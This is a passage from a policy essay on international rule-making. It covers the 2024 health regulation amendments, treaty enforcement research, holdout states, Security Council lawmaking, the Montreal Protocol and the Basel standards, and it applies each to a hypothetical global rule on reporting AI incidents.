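The 2024 amendments added a committee of all the parties to oversee how states carry out the Regulations, but it may not judge or penalise anyone. Its founding article makes it "facilitative and consultative in nature only" and requires it to work in a "non-punitive" way. It must meet at least once every two years, and it may support learning, the exchange of good practice and cooperation. It must also set the terms for a new mechanism that coordinates funding for poorer countries' health systems. The parties had to agree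 the committee's own terms of reference by consensus, so a government that wanted to avoid scrutiny could have blocked stronger ones.

The committee's first meeting was due to run from 31 August to 2 September 2026. On the opening day, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026), writing for the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group, criticised the draft terms, under which the committee would work through "collaboration and peer-learning approaches". They argued that the draft would weaken member states' oversight of both the Regulations and WHO's staff. So people disagree about who controls the committee even though it has no power to punish.

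The United States and the European Union had wanted something closer to a compliance mechanism, but the less demanding model proposed by WHO's African members prevailed. According to *The International Health Regulations and the U.S.* (2024), a briefing by the American health policy organisation KFF, one of the stated US priorities in the talks was to "create a mechanism to improve implementation and compliance". A year after the talks ended, a new US administration rejected the whole package as a threat to sovereignty.

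### The American rejection

The rejection came on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. In a joint statement published by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "prevent international bureaucrats from shaping U.S. domestic policies". They called the amendments a risk to the "national sovereign right to make health policy" and complained that WHO was open to political influence, most notably from China. Several of their points can be compared with the amended Regulations:

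| Claim in the US statement | What the Regulations provide |
|---|---|
| The amendments expand WHO's role in emergencies | Partly right: WHO gains a new level of alert and new tasks in widening access to vaccines and other products |
| "WHO directives" would have undue influence on American health policy | WHO issues recommendations, and these remain non-binding |
| Countries would have to adopt digital health documents | Article 35 allows documents in digital or non-digital form |
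| Countries would develop controls over health information | States must build capacity for risk communication, which includes addressing misinformation, but no article orders censorship |
| The amendments would bind the United States even after it left WHO | Right, unless it rejected them in time |

The Regulations give WHO no power to order lockdowns, although American critics of WHO have also claimed that the amendments would. The joint statement does not mention lockdowns. WHO may advise a government to quarantine people who might be infected or to refuse entry to travellers. A government may compel a traveller to go into isolation when there is an imminent danger, but it decides this itself, under its own law. Article 3 recognises each state's "sovereign right to legislate" on health, though it adds that states should uphold the purpose of the Regulations when they do.

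Defenders of the amendments rely on the same provisions, and on the legal question they are clearly right. *New Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Munoz Tellez, 2025), a commentary for the South Centre, a developing-country think tank, called the rejections misguided because WHO gains no enforcement power and its recommendations are not binding. KFF likewise found that WHO has no authority to dictate domestic policy.

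The complaint about procedure is stronger. Kennedy and Rubio objected that the public had too little say in the amendments, and KFF confirms that much of the negotiation took place behind closed doors, with few drafts released. The Senate would not have had to vote either, because the United States had joined the 2005 version by executive agreement. Someone who cares about self-government may reasonably dislike even light new international duties adopted this way. But the Regulations allowed the United States to reject the amendments, so it is not bound by them and remains under the earlier text. A reservation against particular articles would have been a milder option, and the Bush administration had used a reservation when it accepted the 2005 version.

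### The Pandemic Agreement

Alongside the amendments, WHO's members negotiated WHO's Pandemic Agreement (2025), which they adopted on 20 May 2025 as an ordinary treaty that binds only states that ratify it. The preamble and the guiding principles both affirm state sovereignty, and a separate clause denies WHO's secretariat and its Director-General any authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies. The clause also bars WHO from requiring specific measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. It leaves the parties' own duties intact, so the agreement could bind them, but WHO could not enforce it.

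The WHO Pandemic Agreement does not yet bind any state. States cannot sign it until the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the planned annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return would have fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed their deadline of the May 2026 Assembly, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Once states can sign, the agreement still needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. If a pandemic emergency comes first, the resolution that adopted the agreement only urges states to apply the relevant provisions voluntarily.

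The opt-out amendments bound about 180 states within sixteen months of their adoption, while the treaty had bound none after eighteen months. The comparison is not quite fair, because the treaty's hardest question concerns valuable medicines, and the amendments dealt with access to them mostly by giving WHO tasks and states heavily qualified duties. Still, if a global risk body needed quick and nearly universal rules, an opt-out procedure would probably work better than a series of treaties, as long as each rule required little of states.

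### The managerial view

Scholars have argued for decades about whether the absence of penalties matters. In the 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers with long experience of government, argued that it usually does not. In their view, states mostly sign treaties that suit them, and officials then follow the rules as a matter of routine. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of money, staff or equipment, or social and economic changes beyond a government's control, and few to deliberate cheating.

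If that is right, punishment is the wrong response. Fining a country whose laboratories failed to identify a virus will not improve the laboratories, and sanctions are expensive for the states that impose them. Powerful countries also tend to use sanctions selectively, against governments they dislike for other reasons. The alternative, which political scientists call the managerial approach, is to clarify the rules, review what states have done and help those that struggle to comply.

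The Regulations follow this approach closely. States have five years to build the required capacities and may ask for extensions. WHO must help them on request, and the new committee and funding mechanism are meant to support them too. This seems sensible for many outbreaks, since a health ministry without a working surveillance system cannot report outbreaks it has not detected.

### The case for penalties

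In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states comply with most treaties, but argued that compliance may be high because most treaties ask states for little more than they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's "depth" as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties need little enforcement, but deep ones need stronger penalties because states have more to gain by cheating.

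A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. A government that cares only about the costs and benefits will obey a rule it would like to break if

*p × C ≥ G*,

where *G* is what it would gain from the breach, *C* is the penalty and *p* is the chance of suffering it. Suppose hiding an AI incident saves a country's developers $10 million in lost business, and other states detect and penalise half of all such cases. A penalty of $20 million is then enough to remove the temptation. Now suppose the rule also required developers to stop training for three months after a serious incident, and that ignoring it was worth $2 billion. At the same rate of detection, the penalty would have to be $4 billion. With no penalty at all, the government complies only where the breach gains it nothing.

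Under the health rules, a state can gain by not reporting an outbreak. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and their government reported it quickly. Within days, dozens of countries had banned or restricted travellers from southern Africa. In the formula, *G* was the tourism and trade that South Africa could have kept for a while by saying nothing, and *C* was zero. South Africa reported anyway, which supports the managerial view, but the next government to find a dangerous variant will know that reporting it can bring travel bans.

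Defenders of the managerial view can answer that the formula leaves a lot out, including governments' concern for their reputation and for good relations with the states they deal with every week. The threat of a large penalty may also keep states from joining at all, and a penalty that exists in law may never be used, as when Clinton declined to act on Norway's whaling. A shallow agreement can also deepen. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer contained little more than a promise to cooperate, and states added binding limits on chemicals two years later. But Rhodes and Kemp credit much of the success of those limits to enforcement, so the ozone case supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom at least as much as it supports their opponents.

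Counting breaches cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect high compliance. It is more useful to compare what states did under a treaty with what they would have done without it, but this is hard because states choose which treaties to join. A government that already reports outbreaks promptly is more likely to accept a duty to report them, and its good record will then look like an effect of the treaty.

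The best-known dispute over this problem concerns the formal promise that members of the International Monetary Fund may make not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had made the promise imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the promise mostly screened states, picking out those that were already giving up restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins's answer, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepted that this selection is a serious problem but held that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. It also criticised von Stein's statistical method for relying on strong assumptions. Since experts disagreed about the effect of a clear promise on fairly measurable conduct, estimates for vaguer treaties deserve even more caution.

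### What Hoffman and colleagues found

"International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects", published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, is the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work. Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, led the ten-year project. By his account for Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis covered 53 treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

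Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. In the other five areas, the combined results showed no significant effect in the intended direction. Some treaties were even associated with harm, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by two of the researchers, Poirier and Hoffman. For example, child labour rose after countries joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

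The team also compared treaties by their design. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice associated with better results, while procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms. Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that an enforcement mechanism meant a court, a committee or another legal authority could impose a specific sanction or consequence. The team had planned the comparison in the project's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

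This is the best statistical support available for giving a global risk body real penalties. Poirier and Hoffman conclude from it that new treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" if they lack enforcement. If they are right, the new health committee, which may offer only learning and assistance, will probably change little. But the evidence seems too weak for so firm a conclusion.

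Selection affects treaties as well as states. Governments may put penalties into treaties whose members already agree, or whose subject makes cheating easy to see, and such treaties could do better even without the penalties. Poirier reported that treaties negotiated among a handful of countries had more effect than those with hundreds of signatories. Small groups may find it easier to agree on penalties, so part of the effect attributed to enforcement may come from group size.

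The effects of nearly universal treaties are also hard to measure because there are few non-members to compare with members. Almost every country has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the finding on child labour may reflect repressive governments that signed for diplomatic credit, but it may instead reflect other changes in those countries. The treaty itself is very unlikely to have caused many children to work.

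The method of combining studies also hides how large the effects were. To put results on child labour and trade flows on one scale, the researchers converted them into z-statistics, which measure how far a result stands out from chance variation. A z-statistic grows with both the amount of data and the size of the effect, so a strong average is hard to translate into lives saved or weapons destroyed, and a weak one may only mean that the data were poor. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties without measurable effects may have been too little studied, and that the evidence needs to improve.

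Another of the team's findings seems to conflict with the emphasis on penalties, which cannot apply before a treaty is in force. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from the date of signature than from ratification or entry into force, and the team inferred that negotiating and signing may matter more than the later legal duty. Governments might change course early because they expect penalties later, or enforcement provisions might be a sign of serious intent rather than a cause of good conduct. The published results do not show which explanation is right.

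Later writers have tended to cite the finding more than test it. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a comment on COVID-19 vaccine distribution, cites it as a reason to doubt any vaccine treaty without enforcement, though its author still thinks such a treaty essential. Some evidence from trade policy, however, suggests that adding a penalty to a rule is not always enough. Economists have studied the labour and civil rights clauses in trade agreements, some of them enforceable, and found no sign that the clauses improved labour conditions or civil rights over the period examined.

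How best to enforce an AI reporting rule depends largely on why governments would break it. Some would lack the staff to investigate an incident at a data centre, and a fine would not help them. Others would know what had happened but keep quiet to protect a leading company, which training would not change. Countries with the most advanced AI developers are more likely to be in the second group, and they also have the most to lose by accepting a penalty. A small group of willing states might agree on strong enforcement, but it would achieve little if a country with leading developers stayed outside.

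## Binding states that refuse to agree

A treaty can have strong penalties and still leave out the state that matters most. Often this does little harm, as when a country refuses to join a patent treaty and the members lose some income. But a single country outside a treaty on dangerous pathogens could start the pandemic the treaty was meant to prevent. A country that refuses to join an agreement whose success depends on it is called a holdout state. The usual legal answer to the sovereignty objection is that states have consented to be bound, which isn't true of a holdout.

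### One careless state among ten

Suppose ten states have laboratories that study a virus able to cause a global catastrophe. In nine of them the chance of a disastrous leak is 0.1% a year. The tenth ignores the safety rules, and its chance is 5%. If the leaks are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a given year is

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95) ≈ 5.9%.

The nine careful states could halve their own risk, or they could find some way to make the tenth as careful as they are:

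| Situation | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nine careful states and one careless one | 5.9% | 45% |
| The nine halve their own risk | 5.4% | 43% |
| The tenth becomes as careful as the nine | 1.0% | 10% |

Halving the risk in nine countries might cost billions but lowers the ten-year figure by only about two percentage points. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because most of the danger comes from the least careful participant. Strict rules in the nine could increase the danger if researchers who dislike the rules move to the tenth.

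Climate change works differently because it depends on the world's total emissions, so a small country that stays out of a climate treaty does little damage. One capable state could deflect an asteroid for everybody. AI resembles the virus example if many countries can build dangerous systems. If only two or three can, there are fewer possible holdouts, but each is very hard to pressure.

### The 2022 argument for limiting sovereignty

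*What if states don't listen?*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives four reasons why states fail to act on catastrophic risks: they do not understand the problem, they lack the means, they see too little benefit, or they refuse. The effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on these risks, had put nearly all its effort into the first three. The author, who had studied international law and campaigned against authoritarian governments, thought that many plans for reducing catastrophic risk were "completely unworkable without some restriction of state sovereignty".

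One of the essay's examples is Indonesia, which stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with foreign laboratories. Between July 2005 and December 2007 it had reported 116 human cases, more than any other country, and 81% of those patients died. Indonesian officials complained that foreign companies were using the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford, and in 2011 WHO's members agreed a framework that linked sharing samples to receiving some of the vaccines. Like Indonesia, some states that appear to refuse outright are bargaining, and it is easier to negotiate with them than to override them.

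The essay also answers several objections, the most obvious being that great powers would ignore any limits on their sovereignty. The author replies that powerful states sometimes obey international rulings, and cites the World Trade Organization (WTO), where the United States has lost nearly half its cases and China a third. This is the weakest of the replies. Both countries agreed to the WTO's procedure when they joined, so neither was a holdout. The United States has also blocked new judges for the WTO's appeal body, which has been unable to hear cases since 2019. The small state of Antigua and Barbuda won a case against the United States over online gambling in 2005 but still had no settlement many years later.

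Another objection is that the limits would bind weak states while strong ones escaped them. The author, who comes from a country that has suffered from American military intervention, takes this seriously but argues that selective justice is better than none when the stakes are this high. In the ten-state example, that is true if the careless state is weak, but if it is strong, enforcement against the others leaves nearly all the risk in place. The author adds, as reassurance, that the danger may not arise in poor countries. This makes the problem worse, because selective enforcement adds very little safety if poor countries pose little danger and rich ones cannot be compelled.

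A body created to prevent catastrophes may also expand its mandate until it directs ordinary economic policy. The author concedes this risk for research with both peaceful and military uses, but doubts it for biological or autonomous weapons. The distinction seems fair, because a ban on a particular weapon has a natural limit, while a mandate over "dangerous AI" could extend to much of the economy.

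The author answers the worry that limits would drive dangerous work into secrecy by arguing that catching a few offenders would deter the rest. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows how long a government can avoid being caught when nobody inspects it. One reader agreed that sovereignty was a huge barrier but found the replies "sort of hand-wavy".

The author's practical suggestions include a UN unit that could send investigators anywhere and a procedure for the Secretary-General to recommend sanctions to the Security Council. A state could refuse the investigators entry unless the Council ordered it to let them in, so both ideas depend largely on the Council.

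### Laws made by the Security Council

The UN Security Council has twice made broad laws for every country. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted *Resolution 1373 (2001)*, which required all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them safe haven. The Council set no time limit and did not define terrorism. It took many of these duties from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, so nearly every government was now bound by duties it had been free to refuse.

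The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* did something similar for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It works in four steps:

1. The Council states that the spread of these weapons threatens international peace, which satisfies Article 39 of the Charter.
2. It invokes its powers under Chapter VII.
3. It "decides" that all states shall give no support to private groups seeking such weapons, shall pass and enforce laws against those groups, and shall control the relevant materials, borders and exports.
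4. It sets up a committee of all fifteen Council members and "calls upon" states to send it a first report within six months.

Lawyers normally read "decides" as creating a duty and "calls upon" as making a request, so governments had to pass the laws but arguably did not have to report on them. The resolution binds governments, although it is meant to stop terrorists and smugglers. A resolution imposing the 72-hour rule could take the same form.

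The legal case for such resolutions is fairly strong. Members promised in Article 25 to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties prevail over those under any other treaty. Article 39 lets the Council determine what threatens the peace, and nothing in the Charter confines it to local or temporary threats. In the open debate on Resolution 1540, the British delegate argued that only the Council could act quickly and with enough authority, and the French delegate added that the Council was setting goals and leaving the penalties to each state (United Nations, *Speakers in Security Council Debate on Weapons of Mass Destruction Express Doubts*, 2004).

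Other governments thought the Council was exceeding its role. In *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, India's ambassador, Nambiar (2004), called lawmaking for all states "a function not envisaged in the Charter" and refused to accept any duty arising from treaties India had not joined. South Africa's delegate thought it unjust for the Council to make every country change its laws. Brazil's delegate wanted the text to respect the independence of national legislatures. In *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, Marschik (2005) points out that such resolutions set aside two traditional principles: a state's freedom to refuse a new rule and the legal equality of the states that make it.

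Even so, the vote was unanimous. According to the UN Security Council's official record, Pakistan, then a member, voted in favour after three revisions but stated its view that the Council "cannot legislate for the world".

The way the Council made this law supports the critics more than the wording of the Charter does. According to Arms Control Today, American officials spent three months winning over the other four permanent members and one month on the ten non-permanent members. The remaining 176 UN members could speak in an open debate six days before the vote. In a report on a panel discussion, *The Security Council as World Legislator?*, Chesterman (2006) observes that the qualities making the Council good at policing also make it bad at legislating. Thomas Franck, a lawyer on the panel, proposed requiring the Council to consult regional groups before adopting general rules. That would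 be a modest improvement, but it would not give states outside the Council a vote.

Lawyers still disagree about what this means. In *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council*, Wang (2025) denies that the Council has a general power to legislate but accepts that these resolutions bind states. Wang also finds that the Council has largely stopped adopting them in the past decade, having learned from the reaction to Resolution 1540.

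More than 21 years after the Council asked states to report within six months, 185 had sent in at least one report and eight had not, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). That is a high rate, but a report may describe measures a government only plans to take, and the chair still called full implementation "a long-term task". The committee offers help and sends reminders. In 2004, the British delegate had assured other governments that the resolution was not about coercion or enforcement, which probably helped to get it adopted.

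Laws of this kind rest on the open-ended consent that governments gave when they ratified the Charter. The Charter has no exit clause. The conference that drafted it accepted that a member might leave in exceptional circumstances, but only Indonesia has tried, in 1965, and it returned the following year. In practice, Council lawmaking therefore resembles a treaty with majority voting and no exit.

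### What the veto protects

Each permanent member had a veto over Resolution 1540, and China used its influence to remove a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect shipments, from the draft. The resolution mainly targeted terrorists, whom all five permanent members feared, and required none of the five to give up any weapons. Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, told the Council that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes was "not the most appropriate" one to oversee nuclear weapons, as RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported at the time.

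A resolution on AI incidents would lack this advantage, because its main targets would include American and Chinese companies. Even if both governments let it pass, either could later veto penalties against itself. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on Chapter VII measures.

The United States has used its veto in this way. After the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua against the United States in 1986, Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but the American veto defeated the resolution. Agreement among the permanent members has since become harder to reach, even on nuclear weapons. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that affirmed an existing treaty duty not to place nuclear weapons in orbit.

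The Council could still bind a holdout among the other 188 UN members if no permanent member wanted to protect it. In the ten-state example, this helps if the careless state is small and has no allies.

### How the ozone treaty binds outvoted members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, can bind parties that disagree, but in a more limited way. Its parties can tighten the timetable for any chemical already on the treaty's list through an "adjustment", which needs no ratification. A proposal must circulate for at least six months, and the parties may vote on it only if they try for consensus and fail. In the current text published by UNEP, an adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. It is then "binding on all Parties", including those that voted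 against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

The original voting rule, in UNEP's text of the 1987 version, required two-thirds of the parties voting, who together had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals. That gave the heaviest users, mostly rich countries, a good deal of control. The later rule lets developing countries, as a group, block a change. Members of an AI treaty could strike a similar balance by requiring separate majorities of the states with leading AI developers and of those without.

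In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties used an adjustment to bring forward the end of most CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* describes the Copenhagen adjustments as binding on every party. The parties have in practice adopted adjustments by consensus, so it is uncertain how a government would respond if outvoted on an expensive one. Still, the possibility of a vote presumably makes it harder for one government to hold out for concessions.

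This route rests on earlier consent that is much more specific than consent to the Charter. A state that joins knows which chemicals the others may restrict. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. A party may also withdraw on one year's notice once it has been bound by the basic controls for four years.

### Trade limits on outsiders

Adjustments bind only members, so the Protocol also has rules about trade with countries that never joined. Under the original version of UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members either. Members were also to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those products from non-members.

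Two further rules make the system fairer and harder to evade. According to Duncan Brack, a researcher on trade and the environment, a non-party is exempt from the restrictions if the members find that it follows the same limits and it has supplied data to prove it. Under the current text from UNEP, a state that has accepted the Protocol but rejected the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. A government therefore cannot join for the trade benefits and then ignore the later amendments.

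*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note written for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, gives two reasons for such limits. They encourage countries to join, and they stop outsiders from profiting from efforts they do not share. Brack records that the Protocol's negotiators later disagreed about which reason had mattered more. Some had mainly wanted to bring in as many countries as possible, and others to stop factories from moving to countries without controls.

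Every country has since ratified the ozone treaties, according to UNEP (2018). The trade limits probably contributed, but chemical companies also found workable substitutes, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs. China and India joined only after the fund had been agreed. The record is therefore stronger evidence for trade limits combined with funding and a technical alternative than for trade limits alone.

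The Protocol's trade limits are sovereign choices by the states that joined it. A non-party has no general right to sell chemicals to countries that do not want them, as the Nicaragua judgment implies. A non-party in the WTO might still argue that the limits break WTO rules, which restrict discrimination between members but allow exceptions for health and the environment. No government has brought such a case.

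States could do something similar for AI by selling advanced chips only to countries that have an incident-reporting law and share their reports, whether or not those countries have joined the treaty. Letting non-members qualify would make the limits much easier to defend, because a government that disliked international treaties could stay out of this one and still buy chips.

### Outcasting

The Yale law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this kind of enforcement "outcasting," in which a group denies a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation instead of using force. They argue that international law works largely this way and is still law, although no world police force enforces it. One of their examples is medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police. A man whom the courts declared an outlaw lost the protection of the law, so other Icelanders could refuse him shelter or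 even kill him.

Outcasting a member can rest on that state's earlier consent, while outcasting an outsider can rest on other states' sovereign choices. A state that joins the WTO agrees that if it loses a case, the WTO may allow the winner to raise tariffs against it. Ozone treaty members that refuse to trade with an outsider are using their own freedom to choose trading partners. Pressure on an outsider could still become unlawful if it were heavy enough to count as coercion. Financial blacklists work on a similar principle, though banks do much of the excluding.

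Outcasting works only if the excluded state loses more than it gains by refusing. Suppose a state gains $2 billion a year by staying outside an AI treaty, and access to advanced chips is worth $5 billion a year to it. Cutting off all access would make joining worthwhile. But if sellers outside the treaty replaced two-thirds of the supply, which one large supplier could do alone, the loss would fall to about $1.7 billion and the state would be better off holding out.

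A group must also be able to withhold the benefits. A lower risk of a pandemic protects everyone, including the country that did nothing to reduce it, so members have to withhold something else, such as trade or technology. They should choose carefully, because withholding some things would increase the danger to everyone. In the ten-state example, denying the careless state advice on laboratory safety would make a leak more likely. Withholding vaccines or methods for controlling dangerous AI systems would create the same problem.

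Some governments will accept almost any loss rather than comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and has kept its weapons despite some of the heaviest sanctions in the world. A country as large as the United States or China is also very difficult to exclude, because the states excluding it would lose so much themselves.

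### Rewriting the Charter

The most ambitious way to bind holdouts is to give the UN a legislature. In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, Lopez-Claros, Groff and Dahl propose a revised Charter under which the General Assembly could make binding laws on security, peace and the global environment. Seats would depend partly on population, with 40 representatives for each of the three largest countries and one for each of the 40 smallest. After a sixteen-year transition, voters would elect all representatives directly.

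A 24-member Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council. The International Court of Justice could hear legal disputes without the consent of the states concerned. If a state ignored the Court, the Assembly could support sanctions and, as a last resort, send in a standing UN force of 500,000 to a million volunteers. Lopez-Claros and his colleagues estimate that a force of 800,000 would cost about $70 billion a year.

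Under this plan, the 72-hour rule would bind every state and be enforceable against all of them, if it fell within one of the Assembly's listed powers. But the plan needs an amendment to the UN Charter, which is difficult to pass. Article 108 requires two-thirds of the General Assembly to adopt an amendment and two-thirds of UN members to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The amendment then applies to all members. With 193 members, 129 ratifications could bind the other 64 against their will, provided that none of them was a permanent member. Like the ozone adjustments, this rests on earlier consent, because every state accepted Article 108 when it joined.

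The permanent members have sometimes changed their minds. In 1963 France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen, and the United States and Britain abstained. All four had ratified the change by 1965, but that amendment left their vetoes intact. The new plan would abolish the veto and reserve permanent seats for the three most populous countries. Britain, France and Russia would therefore also lose their permanent seats, which leaves them little apparent reason to ratify it.

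Lopez-Claros and colleagues expect resistance and suggest three ways around it:

- **Amend the amendment rule first**, so that later changes no longer need every permanent member. This change would itself fall under Article 108, so any one of the five could block it.
- **Change the rule through practice**, relying on the will of a large majority of governments. There is a partial precedent. The Charter seems to require the permanent members' positive votes, but the Council has long treated an abstention as no obstacle, and the International Court of Justice accepted this in its Namibia opinion. The permanent members had gone along with that practice, however, and they would presumably resist one that took away their veto.
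- **Start a new organisation** under a separate charter, as states did when they created the International Criminal Court without the support of some great powers.

A new organisation is the most realistic of these, and it would rest on its members' consent. But the United States, China and Russia have all stayed out of the Criminal Court, and they could stay out of the new body as well. Its members could restrict their own trade with outsiders, which they are largely free to do already. If they sent the standing force to impose AI rules on a non-member, they could not justify it by that country's consent or by their own sovereign rights, and that country might have nuclear weapons.

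## How non-binding advice gains force when others adopt it

Non-binding advice becomes semi-enforceable when another institution's law, court, list or contract relies on it and attaches consequences to ignoring it. Even governments that would never accept a world legislature sometimes find such advice hard to ignore. A global risk body that only assesses and recommends could gain some force in this way without holding any power over states.

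### What counts as semi-enforceable

Advice is semi-enforceable if somebody can penalize those who ignore it, and if that power comes from another institution's decision to rely on the advice. For example, a regulator could enforce the 72-hour recommendation if its parliament had made the limit law, and a customer could do so if its contract referred to the limit. If nobody has such power, the advice is at most influential, like the 1884 recommendation of the Greenwich meridian.

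Binding rules differ from semi-enforceable advice because they create a duty to comply. A government that hides an outbreak breaks its duty under the International Health Regulations even if nobody penalises it. If it ignores semi-enforceable advice, it breaks no duty to the body that wrote the advice, though it may break another rule that refers to it, such as one in a trade treaty.

The consequences of ignoring advice may fall on companies rather than their government, so the advice can be semi-enforceable against a developer but not against the state where it is based. How the other institution adopts the advice also matters. If a law copies the 72-hour limit, the limit stays the same until lawmakers amend it, whereas a law that requires reports "within the time the global risk body recommends" changes whenever the body revises its advice, without another vote.

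Financial blacklists and aviation safety ratings also create such costs, mainly by limiting access to banks and foreign airports. The other main routes are national law, regional law, treaties, courts and contracts.

### National law: the Basel bank standards

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. It writes standards for how much capital banks should have. Capital is the shareholders' money and retained profits that absorb losses before depositors suffer any. Its charter gives the committee no formal supranational authority, and its decisions have no legal force.

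A Basel standard takes effect in three steps. The Basel Committee publishes it after its members' central bank governors and heads of supervision approve it. Each member's legislature or regulator writes it into domestic law. The national supervisor can then order a bank that falls short to raise more capital, stop it from paying dividends or, in a serious case, close it.

The latest package, Basel III, includes an "output floor". Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a model that makes the loans look safer lets a bank hold less capital. Once the floor is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives. Suppose the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's model gives €60 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €4.8 billion under its own model but €5.8 billion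 under the floor. It would have to hold the extra €1 billion only if its country had enacted the floor.

The final Basel III standards were due to apply from 1 January 2023. According to the Basel Committee's *RCAP on timeliness* (2025), the output floor and the new rules on credit risk were in force in around 80% of member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. The new rules on market risk, which cover losses from trading, were in force in nearly 40%. Only about a third of jurisdictions had fully implemented every revised standard, and Turkey and India had none of them in full effect, as the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall*. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 75%, but this includes members that were only about to implement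 the standards.

The largest members have been among the most hesitant. American regulators proposed rules for the last parts of Basel III in March 2026, more than three years late. They expected these and two related proposals to modestly reduce the amount of capital in the banking system (Federal Reserve, 2026, *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework*). *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the United States has also rejected the output floor, which leaves the EU with awkward choices about its own. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

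The EU had enacted everything except the market risk rules by January 2025. It postponed those for two years. In June 2026, the European Commission adopted a multiplier that would offset their effect on banks' capital for three years from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or member governments objected. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* describes this as keeping a level playing field. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) calls it a delay, which seems the plainer description of what banks will experience.

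This record is better than the Committee's lack of legal power would suggest. Most members enacted costly rules that nobody could force on them, and several did so even though a major competitor had not. But the members write the standards, so they are unlikely to agree on anything they find intolerable. No court can penalise a member that fails to enact a standard, and its banks may even gain an advantage. Basel standards therefore mostly influence governments, though they are costly for banks to ignore once a country has enacted them.

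The 72-hour recommendation could follow the same course. One parliament might enact it, allowing its regulator to fine a developer that waits three weeks to report an incident. A second might choose a seven-day limit, and a third, in a country with a leading developer, might wait to see what the first two do. Competition might slow adoption less in this case, because incident reporting costs a company far less than a billion euros of extra capital, but any country could still decline to pass a reporting law.

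### Regional law: the OECD's definition of AI

A regional legislature can give advice legal force in many countries at once. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019. It defined an AI system but, as an OECD recommendation, created no legal duty.

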